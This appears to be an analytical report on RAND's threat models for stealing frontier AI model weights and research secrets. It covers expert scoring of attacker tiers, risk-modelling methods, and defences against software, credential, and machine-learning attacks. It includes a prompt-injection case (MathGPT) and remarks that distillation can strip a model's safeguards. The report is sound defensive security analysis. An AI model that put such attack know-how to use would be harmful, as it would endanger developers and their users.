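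The final list has 44 vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 as inherited from the 2024 report and six as new, but the published tables don't match this. Only 30 of the 2024 vectors reappear in the 2026 table under the same or a similar name. The eight that don't reappear include password guessing and model distillation. The other 14 entries in the 2026 table, including the six described as new, have no direct counterpart in 2024. Some of the eight not described as new are parts of older vectors that now have their own entry, such as seduction, which the 2024 report mentioned only in its general introduction to human intelligence. The totals of 38 and 44 therefore don't show that research secrets are exposed to exactly six more kinds of attack than model weights.

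### A small circle of experts

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed in 2024, 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations. They know how these companies handle their weights, which few outsiders do. But people from a handful of companies are likely to share assumptions about which attacks are realistic, and those companies would have to pay for any defences RAND recommended.

Asking interviewees whom to contact next, which social scientists call snowball sampling, can make this worse. It works well in closed professions, where outsiders don't know whom to ask, but people tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect, who may think as they do.

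The mix of specialists was also uneven. RAND interviewed only two people as experts on insider threats, although it reports that experts generally agreed insiders were a significant source of risk. The 2026 study had three specialists in human intelligence among its 20 participants, a much larger share, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, even though its subject was the secrets of AI researchers. After drafting their framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also asked for comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, which added more people from much the same circle.

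Small numbers are a particular problem for vectors that qualified by majority, because only the experts who commented on a vector counted towards its majority. If five experts commented on an unproven attack, three could put it on the list.

RAND addresses such concerns mostly in how it presents the results. It says that the list is illustrative, not exhaustive, that including a conclusion doesn't mean every expert supported it, and that the report is only a first step. These warnings are fair, but a developer can't tell from them which vectors a different group of experts would have added or removed.

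### Evidence that readers cannot check

Testimony about secret attacks is the hardest part of the list to assess. "Several experts" could mean two, and if both worked for the same agency, they may have heard about the same incident from the same colleague. RAND doesn't say how it accounted for this.

Many classified networks run automatic tests to check whether systems that should be isolated can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. If this is right, isolating model weights is much less reliable than it sounds, but readers don't know how many networks the figure covers or how serious the incidents were.

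The published evidence is uneven too. RAND's appendix lists confirmed break-ins alongside laboratory experiments and allegations, such as a hypothesis that a Russian government cryptography standard contains a deliberate weakness.

RAND argues that leaving out secret evidence would be worse. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. One historical precedent is differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers. It became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it then. A list of attacks compiled from public sources in 1980 would not have included it.

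Public cases are a biased sample because they include only operations that someone detected or leaked. This is a convincing argument, at least in principle, for accepting testimony from interviews as well. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, whereas a spy who steals a file may never be noticed. RAND's list is therefore likely to be most complete for criminals and least complete for the most capable attacker tiers, OC4 and OC5, where it is also hardest for a developer to check. RAND assumes that states have methods not on the list. A developer preparing for those tiers should treat the 38 vectors as a minimum and keep some defences that don't depend on knowing how the attacker got in, such as a limit on how much data can leave the system.

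### More structured ways of asking experts

The Delphi method, which originated at RAND in the 1950s, is one way to address some of these problems. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then circulate a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their views over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and because everyone answers the same questions, the organisers can see how many people considered each item.

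The two RAND studies used parts of the Delphi process, collecting individual opinions and then showing experts a draft. In a full Delphi process, every expert would have judged every proposed vector, with "don't know" as a possible answer, and the studies could have published the vote count. But this would not have made the group more diverse, and anonymous experts can still share blind spots.

Calibrated weighting, a method associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more influence to experts who answer test questions accurately and whose confidence matches their accuracy. The organisers already know the answers, and participants say how certain they are of their own. For an AI developer's threat model, the questions could be about how intruders got in during past breaches that the experts had not studied. Such questions are hard to find for OC5. Someone who can judge how criminals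 steal passwords may know little about what an intelligence agency can do to a tamper-resistant chip, and the cases that would test this are mostly secret.

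## How experts score which attacker can do what

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) scored how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors was for each of the five attacker tiers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They attached a range of probabilities to each score. The table shows these ranges and how many vectors got each score.

| Score | Chance of success | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
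|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20–40% | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 40–60% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 60–80% | 0 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | Over 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

An amateur scores above 1 on 10 vectors, such as tricking employees or exploiting software that the victim hasn't updated. A lone professional does so on 15 and an OC3 attacker on 29. The increase from 15 to 29 is the largest from one tier to the next, partly because OC3 includes insiders as well as criminal syndicates. The scores for bribery and extortion, for example, both rise from 1 to 4.

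OC5 differs from OC4 mainly in how reliably it succeeds. Only one more attack vector, military takeover, scores above 1, but the number scoring 5 rises from nine to 20.

### What a score means

RAND gave the experts definitions so that they would all answer the same question. Each score estimates the chance that a single operation from the tier would succeed with the attack in the real world. The victim is an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1. If the attack is to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts had to assume the company had it.

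An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if they would need several more attacks to copy them. Exploiting a flaw to run code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count.

The estimate combines whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to, given the costs and risks. Military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5. Any major army could occupy an office building, so these low scores must mostly reflect doubt that a government would order it to. A developer can't tell from a score how much of it reflects inability and how much reflects reluctance. The difference matters because a government can lose its reluctance within days in a crisis, while a new technical ability usually takes much longer to build.

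It is less clear which attacker the experts had in mind. The definitions specify the actor in each tier who is best at the attack, but a note under the score table refers to "a single arbitrary actor". The two are very different in OC3, which groups syndicates with disgruntled employees. The first reading is safer because the experts were given those definitions.

RAND describes a vector with a score of 1, the lowest, as "likely infeasible", but that score covers any chance of success up to 20 percent. Few companies would ignore a 20 percent chance of losing their most valuable file, yet a one-in-a-million chance gets the same score. A developer therefore has to decide which is closer to the truth for each vector.

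The scores also date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors they thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific attacks.

### How RAND combined the opinions

RAND first asked the experts for their own estimates. In later rounds it showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could discuss the scores in person.

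The published figures are roughly averages. They can't be exact because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND's researchers had to decide how far a comment should move a score. RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion.

The researchers disregarded any expert claim that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a tier could not carry out an attack when several attackers in that tier already had. This is sensible, but it mostly pushes scores up, because claims that an attack is feasible are harder to disprove than claims that it isn't. Failed attempts rarely become public. A few known successes also don't show how often an attack works.

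Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This made good use of their time, but people who see a tentative number tend to stay close to it, and an expert who didn't comment on a score may have had no opinion about it.

RAND doesn't publish how much the experts disagreed about each score. A 3 could mean that everyone expected roughly even odds, or that half the experts thought the attack was easy and the other half thought it nearly impossible.

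### The attacks that need a state

According to RAND, eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3, with scores of 1, but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nine rows of the score table fit this description:

| Attack vector | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors in algorithms, protocols or products | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 2 | 3 |
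| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage attacks (pressure on the company itself) | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |

RAND's eight are most likely the vectors that score above 1 for OC4, which leaves out military takeover. The report's summary gives a different figure, "about a dozen" vectors that are likely infeasible for attackers other than states. The list is more useful to a developer than any of these totals. Developers can give these attacks a low priority if they only need to stop criminals and insiders, but not if they are worried about a foreign government.

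Five of the eight vectors score only 2 for OC4, so even a standard state operation that tried one would probably fail. The same operation has a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding with nine other vectors, including social engineering and attacks on software that the victim hasn't updated. Updating software is therefore a higher priority for a developer than shielding its offices against radio emissions.

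### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or misusing passwords. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

The experts disagreed widely about wiretaps and other unusual ways of reaching data, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence. RAND singles out two vectors as especially divisive. One is side-channel attacks, which extract information from a device's physical behaviour, such as its radio emissions. The other is direct access to zero-days at scale, which scores 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

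The disagreement affects the state-only vectors most, so their scores are among the least certain in the table. Six of the eight belong to categories on which opinions varied widely, and all eight depend on estimates for OC4 and OC5.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from unequal knowledge. RAND notes that even some senior security experts don't know about certain attack tools or assume they don't work, especially tools held by well-resourced states. Averaging can hide what the better-informed experts know. If two experts have seen a tool in use and give it a 4, while six have never heard of it and give it a 1, the average is 1.75, which rounds to 2. But people who have spent their careers on such tools may overrate them, and readers can't tell from the score table which explanation is right.

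Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split when they asked experts about defences. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, but most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

### Yes-or-no ratings and gap scores

For their study of research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts a simpler yes-or-no question about whether each vector was feasible. The researchers then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. One chapter of their report says that the experts rated vectors from 1 to 5, as in 2024, but the description of the method shows that the experts gave only yes-or-no answers. The chapter also refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing research into compartments.

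Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, which helps when there are 44 vectors and five tiers. But the converted score shows how many experts consider an attack feasible, and doesn't directly show how likely it is to succeed. Suppose 20 experts all give an attack a 55 percent chance of success. On the 2024 scale, it scores 3. If they are asked whether the attack is feasible, all 20 might say yes, which would presumably give it a 5. If ten are certain that an attack works and ten are certain that it doesn't, the score would be near the middle, although none of them thinks the chance of success is near 50 percent.

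This makes comparing the two studies risky. In the study of model weights, software supply chain attacks, which come through outside code that a company builds into its software, scored 1 for OC1. In the study of research secrets, the experts rated them as highly feasible for every tier. The attacks may have become easier between the two rounds of scoring. Research secrets are also on many more computers than model weights, which gives amateurs more targets. But some of the difference could come from the change in scoring.

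The experts also rated how well each vector could be countered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the two ratings to calculate "gap scores", which show where a security level is too weak or too strong for the attackers it should stop. They don't give the formula, but subtraction shows the idea. If OC3 attackers score 4 on an attack and the SL3 defences against it score 2, the gap of 2 suggests that the level needs stronger measures. If the figures are the other way round, the level may demand expensive measures that it doesn't need. (These numbers are invented.)

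Gap scores are useful because the 2024 scores only describe attacks on a poorly protected company, so those scores can't show whether a proposed defence is good enough. But a gap score combines two sets of opinions, so it has the uncertainty of both. The researchers used gap scores to adjust their security levels, not as a measure of risk.

### Why the scores cannot be multiplied

How likely it is that someone will steal a developer's weights depends on how many attackers try, how many steps they need and how many routes they have. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

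Suppose ten attackers each make one independent attempt with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. An attack that is unlikely to succeed in a single operation can therefore be likely to succeed at least once over a year with many attempts.

Extra steps lower the attacker's chance of success. If a theft requires three steps and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the theft succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of the time. If the attacker has two independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.875 × 0.875), or about 23 percent.

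Multiplying RAND's scores in the same way doesn't work, for several reasons. The simplest is that each score stands for a range of probabilities. A score of 3 covers 40 to 60 percent, so three steps that each score 3 would have a combined chance of anything from 6 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) to 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

The scores also overlap. When the experts scored an attack, they took into account whether the attacker could carry out the other attacks it depends on. For example, if an intruder needs a stolen password to extend their access, the score for extending access already includes the difficulty of getting the password. Multiplying the two scores would count that difficulty twice. It would also count the attacker's willingness twice, even though someone who has decided to steal the weights doesn't decide again at each step.

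Multiplying the chances of success at each step also wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose attackers have a 90 percent chance of success at each step against the careless half of companies, and a 10 percent chance against the careful half. The average chance at each step is 50 percent, so multiplying suggests that a three-step attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. But the attack succeeds 73 percent of the time against careless companies and 0.1 percent of the time against careful ones, which averages to 36.5 percent, about three times the multiplied estimate.

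Treating repeated attempts as independent can overstate the risk. If one company in ten has a certain flaw, and ten attackers all look for that flaw in the same company, the chance that any of them succeeds is still 10 percent, because they will either all find it or all fail.

Finally, the scores describe a company at SL1. A frontier developer has better protection, so an attack that works 70 percent of the time against an average company may rarely work against a frontier developer. The scores are suitable for ranking attacks and deciding the tier at which each one becomes a concern. RAND says the scores leave out attackers' skill in combining vectors.

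### Models built from explicit probabilities

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), a group led by the research organisation SaferAI, have tried to produce estimates that can be combined. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numbers are easier to check than words. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to disprove, but if someone predicts a tenfold rise and nothing happens, they know their model needs revising. Numbers also let regulators set limits. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

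The group applied this approach to cyberattacks in a companion paper. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios and used RAND's tiers to describe the attackers. The scenarios range from phishing by an OC1 amateur to espionage by an OC5 state operation. The expected damage in each is the product of four factors:

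- the number of attackers;
- the number of attempts each attacker makes per year;
- the probability that an attempt succeeds;
- the damage from each success.

In a hypothetical example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The total damage would be $20 million a year.

To estimate the probability of success, they divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and moving through it. For each step, they asked how likely it was to succeed if the previous step had succeeded. Probabilities of this kind can be multiplied even when the steps are related. In the example of careless and careful companies, the first step has a 50 percent chance of success. An attacker who gets through it is probably dealing with a careless company, so the chance rises to 82 percent for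 the second step and 89 percent for the third. Multiplying the three gives the correct answer, 36.5 percent.

This works only if the experts take all the earlier steps into account. Murray and colleagues asked only about the previous step, reasoning that an attack fails if any step fails. An expert who took the question literally would give the third step 82 percent in this example, and the total would be 34 percent.

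The researchers first used published data on past attacks to estimate each factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. An expert reviewed each model. The researchers then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems of increasing ability. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each factor, these experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then gave a second set of estimates.

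This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one scenario, in which an OC3 group attacks a small or medium-sized company with ransomware. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different specialities, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Monte Carlo simulation is used to combine the estimates. A computer picks a random value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplies the values together, then repeats this many times for all the experts. The result is a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure, so readers can see how uncertain the estimate is.

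In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated damage. On the ransomware scenario, human experts and experts simulated by AI gave similar probabilities, which differed by 6 percent on average and 15 percent at most. But for quantities, such as the number of attackers, the AI's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the two groups' predicted increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

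The human experts were not always consistent either. Someone who disagrees with the rest of the group should usually be less certain and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 is perfect. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, which suggests that some experts were too confident or not confident enough. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from.

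In two scenarios, including OC5 espionage, the AI-simulated experts' estimates made AI help appear to reduce the damage. These simulated experts argued that current AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, but part of the apparent reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which left out some of the worst cases and so lowered the average.

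These models are better than RAND's scores at showing how the steps of an attack combine and how much the experts disagree. But they don't settle what states can do, the question that divided RAND's experts most. The human panel considered only an OC3 attack, so the AI-assisted estimates for OC4 and OC5 come from simulated experts. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because the five were too similar.

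None of the nine scenarios involves stealing model weights. Each scenario's model follows a single path and doesn't account for defenders improving their protection in response. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. A developer can still use their method on its own systems by choosing one realistic route to the weights and asking its security staff how likely each step is to succeed if all the earlier ones have.

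## Attacks through software, credentials and the model itself

Twenty of RAND's 38 attack vectors work mainly through software. The table gives RAND's 2024 feasibility scores for these twenty, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They include nine of the ten vectors on which an amateur scores above 1.

| Category | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
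| | Reported flaws without a full fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Password guessing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding existing access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in encryption or login schemes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
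| | Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Flaws in the access control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Secret material behind a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing security | Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Less secure ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
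| | Tampered machine learning components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Prompts that trigger code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Extraction of weights from answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Imitation by distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

### Software flaws, from old to unknown

How hard it is to exploit a software flaw depends mostly on who else knows about it.

The easiest flaws to exploit are those the maker has fixed, on computers whose owners haven't installed the update. Ready-made toolkits check a system for many known flaws automatically, so the attacker needs very little expertise. The SamSam gang relied on flaws of this kind.

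The breach of LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, started on an employee's personal computer. According to RAND, the intruder exploited a flaw in a media program there, more than two years after the maker had released a fix. The intruder then recorded what the employee typed and used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. Prompt updates would have stopped this, but a company that updates only its own machines can miss its employees' personal computers.

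Updates don't help against flaws that the maker knows about but hasn't fully fixed. Microsoft took months to properly fix a flaw called ProxyNotShell, which attackers used in one of the largest hacks in British history. Other flaws need a separate fix from each manufacturer. In January 2024, researchers published a set of flaws in start-up code that many computer manufacturers share, and some of those manufacturers had not yet issued a fix.

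To use such a flaw, an attacker has to act before the fix arrives and find a target that runs the affected software. This may be why OC3 scores only 3 here but 4 on individual zero-days, which are harder to find. A developer can protect itself by removing software it doesn't need and limiting what outsiders can connect to. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He means that a large attack surface, which is everything an attacker can try to get in through, will contain a flaw somewhere.

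Zero-days take more money or skill. RAND found market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's budget, and the most expensive would cost two and a half times an OC3 syndicate's budget. Attackers who find their own can often use them for longer. An earlier RAND study estimated that half of all zero-days stay unknown to outsiders for more than five years after an exploit developer finds them.

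Buyers don't always need to handle the flaw themselves. NSO Group, a private company, developed a tool that for years let its clients run spyware on any iPhone without the owner noticing. Even security specialists are vulnerable. In the Triangulation operation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, which sells security software.

An attacker can choose a target first and then look for a way in. RAND gives the example of Operation Aurora, in which attackers sent deceptive messages to chosen employees and compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading US companies. Alternatively, an attacker can look for flaws in software that almost everyone uses and save them for future operations. These flaws are harder to find, but the effort is easier to justify for an agency that runs many operations.

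A state can also collect other people's discoveries. Chinese law requires researchers to report new flaws to the government before they tell the software's maker. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them for its own use. States can steal exploits from each other too, and one Chinese group used an American exploit for at least four years before anyone else discovered it. A criminal syndicate might buy a few zero-days, but it can't use the law to obtain a steady supply. This helps explain why OC3 scores only 2 on zero-days at scale, while OC4 scores 4.

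A large stock of zero-days weakens layered defences. Suppose each zero-day has a 5 percent chance of defeating any given layer of software protection. This figure is invented, and all the chances are assumed to be independent. An attacker with two zero-days has about a 10 percent chance of getting through one layer and about a 1 in 11,000 chance of getting through four. An attacker with 50 has a 92 percent chance of getting through one layer and a 73 percent chance of getting through four.

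Adding more software of the same kind is therefore a poor defence against OC4 attackers. RAND's SL4 requires four independent layers of security, but it also moves the most important protections into hardware, on the assumption that software alone can't be relied on to stop an attacker with so many flaws to choose from.

### Stolen passwords and keys

Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens that prove who a user is. An attacker who steals them can often bypass defences against software flaws, because the system treats the intruder as a legitimate user.

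Social engineering is the most accessible way to get credentials. Many companies use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But RAND found a phishing service that could get around it for $400 a month, less than half an OC1 attacker's budget. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, used social engineering and related methods to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and the login company Okta.

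RAND's SL2 requires physical security keys for sensitive access. The keys check that a website is genuine before they respond, so a fake login page gets nothing useful from them. A company that uses only codes from phones still depends on its employees to spot the fake page.

Password guessing needs even less contact with the victim. About 6 percent of passwords are among the 1,000 most common, so in a company with 500 employees and no password rules, about 30 people would probably use one of these. Extra resources help attackers little against a long, random password, which may be why even OC4 scores only 3. Password managers and strict rules can eliminate most of the easily guessed passwords.

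Some companies publish their credentials by accident. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contain an unprotected secret. Toyota and Microsoft both had breaches after exposing credentials there. Any patient attacker can find exposed credentials, but defenders can also search for them automatically. Keeping keys in a dedicated management system also gives programmers less reason to paste them into code.

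Intruders often use one weak account to reach a more powerful one. The hackers who attacked the Sands casino company broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's credentials on it, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. In 2012, hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had already been breached.

RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" accounts, which give administrators or legal staff emergency access to sensitive systems. A single account may give access to everything that several layers of encryption protect, and some holders have little technical training. A developer can limit the damage by giving each account only the access it needs and requiring a second person to approve any action involving the weights.

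### Attacks on the access control system

Access control includes encryption, login checks and the software that decides who can open which file. Defeating it can give an attacker far more access than one employee has, but is much harder. OC1 and OC2 score 1 on all four vectors in this category.

Cryptography can fail because of a flaw in its mathematics, as happened with MD5, a method for reducing a file to a short fingerprint. Trusted organisations used to sign these fingerprints to confirm that a website or program was genuine. But if an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one also works for the malicious one. In 2008, academics showed that they could use this weakness to create a fake certificate authority, the kind of organisation that vouches for websites. In 2012, researchers discovered that attackers had used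 the same kind of weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate and spread Flame, a piece of malicious software.

In 2024, before AI systems began to find weaknesses in encryption schemes, RAND expected that only a few states would be able to break the most important ones. It also warned that a state could use a successful method perhaps 10,000 times a year, because finding the method takes most of the resources. Attackers without this ability can look for mistakes in the code that implements the encryption. RAND cites a review of 269 such flaws reported between 2011 and 2014.

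States are the main users of backdoors, which are deliberate weaknesses in a product. An attacker has to weaken the product before the victim starts using it, keep the secret for years and hope that the victim chooses that product. This only makes sense for an organisation with many targets and influence over manufacturers or technical standards. For example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, an encryption machine company, and weakened the machines it sold.

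An export version of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use around the world, had a backdoor that reduced its keys to 32 bits. A computer that tested a million keys a second would get through all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible keys in 72 minutes. The weakness existed from 1995, but the public learned of it only in 2023.

Even OC5 scores only 2 on intentional backdoors, partly because a state can't be sure that every target will use the product it has weakened. RAND also notes that some large technology companies, not just governments, have enough influence to introduce a backdoor.

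An attacker can also undermine a system by stealing a third party's secret. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, exposing the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. The attack worked without any flaw in Google's systems, because browsers trusted DigiNotar to certify which sites were genuine.

States benefit most from such secrets, because spying with a false certificate also requires intercepting the victim's connection, which is much easier for a government that controls the network. RAND describes this vector as probably available only to very well-resourced attackers. But it gives both OC3 and OC4 a score of 2, so a developer shouldn't rule out a criminal group that steals a key from a careless supplier.

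Developers can't do much about a weakness in a product that everyone believes is safe, but they can combine products from different makers so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 adds an audit of the code in security hardware, and SL5 adds mathematical checks of the most important components and strict limits on who can supply them.

### Forgotten copies and wrong settings

Weak attackers can breach strong systems when the owner makes a mistake. Finding a database left open to the internet without a password takes time but almost no skill. In 2017, attackers got into nearly 23,000 such databases and demanded ransoms from their owners.

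In 2023, Microsoft accidentally gave the public access to 38 terabytes of confidential data, the size of 19 copies of a two-terabyte model. The data included passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The company had meant to share a smaller set of files, but the link it issued carried broader permissions.

The scores for misconfiguration barely rise across the tiers, from 2 for OC1 to 3 for OC5. More staff and money help an attacker search for mistakes, but the attack only works if the victim has made one.

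Extra copies of sensitive data are a similar problem, but OC4 and OC5 both score 5. Large organisations tend to have extra copies somewhere, and a team with a year to look will probably find one. Attackers exploited a less secure system where Uber kept backups of user data. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop that a thief stole.

A developer could secure the official weights file very well and still lose the model through another copy. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint is almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Researchers may also make temporary copies for experiments and forget to delete them.

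Attackers can also bypass newer protections by using old login methods, as they did when they compromised the software company Citrix through an email login that lacked the stronger checks used elsewhere. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the control panels for their cloud software open to the internet without a password.

Developers can fix all of these problems with ordinary technology. At SL2, they keep weights on servers and off employees' own devices, track every copy on the network and check settings for errors. At SL3, they manage all weight storage centrally. The difficulty is organisational, because the security team has to know about every copy, including those that researchers made in a hurry.

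### Machine learning software and prompts that run code

AI developers depend on large collections of specialised software to train and run models. RAND considers this software less secure than what most engineers are used to, because its developers work quickly and include many unchecked outside components. In 2024, serious flaws still appeared often in graphics chip drivers, and the makers of these drivers had no public programmes that paid researchers to report such flaws.

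A flaw that researchers revealed in January 2024 let one program read data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory, which could include model weights or answers to customers. The attacker had to be running a program on the same machine already, so the flaw was most useful as a later step in an attack.

Attackers have also replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit, with a malicious package that collected sensitive data from the computers where it was installed. OC3 scores 4 on both flawed and tampered machine learning software, so developers who expect attacks only from criminals still need defences against both. SL3 allows only a small amount of trusted outside code near the weights, and SL4 requires evidence of how each piece of software was built.

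Attackers can get into a system through a model that can run code. MathGPT, an online application, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn mathematics questions into short programs, which it then ran. Without having to break into anything first, a user worded a request so that the model wrote a different program, and this exposed private settings on the application's server.

On prompts that trigger code, OC1 scores 2, OC2 scores 3 and OC5 scores only 4. Skill with prompts matters more here than money. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests helps, but it is safer to assume that some will succeed and to run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords and no connection to the weights.

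### Working out the weights from the answers

Model extraction would give an attacker a real copy of the weights without any intrusion. It is possible in principle because every answer from a model contains some information about its weights.

The size of modern models is a major obstacle. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each answer reveals 1,000 independent numbers about them. The attacker would need at least a billion answers, and would then have to solve an enormous mathematical problem. (These figures are invented, and an ordinary text answer gives away its information in a much less convenient form.)

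OC1 to OC3 therefore score 1. A developer can make extraction harder by limiting questions per account, revealing less numerical detail with each answer, and making every response take the same time so that attackers learn nothing from the timing.

The experts were uncertain about AI-specific attacks partly because, as RAND notes, the field was new and had few real cases to learn from. Developers had not designed current models to resist extraction, but no one had shown that extraction would work on a whole frontier model. It was also unclear whether part of the weights alone would be useful to a thief. An AI attack may also stop working when a developer changes how its next model answers questions, unlike an attack on a well-known type of database.

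Given this uncertainty, a developer shouldn't take a score of 1 for extraction as reassurance, but also has little basis for spending heavily on a defence that nobody has tested against a realistic attack. The evidence on distillation has improved a great deal since 2024.

### How distillation differs from copying weights

A company distils a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. These may include reasoning steps, which teach the new model how to approach a problem as well as what to conclude.

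A thief who steals the weights gets the same model with all its abilities, while distillation produces a different model that has learned some of them, mostly in the subjects its maker asked the original about. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can make similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

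The distiller also needs a reasonably good model to start with, and the chips and engineers to train it, whereas a thief with the weights needs only the means to run them. But distillation doesn't require hacking, and a company can repeat it whenever its rival releases a better model.

Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports another of Kratsios's concerns, that distillation can remove safeguards. This is plausible because the distiller chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. A distilled model may therefore never acquire the safeguards that someone who stole the weights would have to remove through extra training.

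US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that Chinese companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). That may be true of a company that only distils, but another could use distillation to catch up and spend the money it saves on its own research.

### The September 2026 advisory

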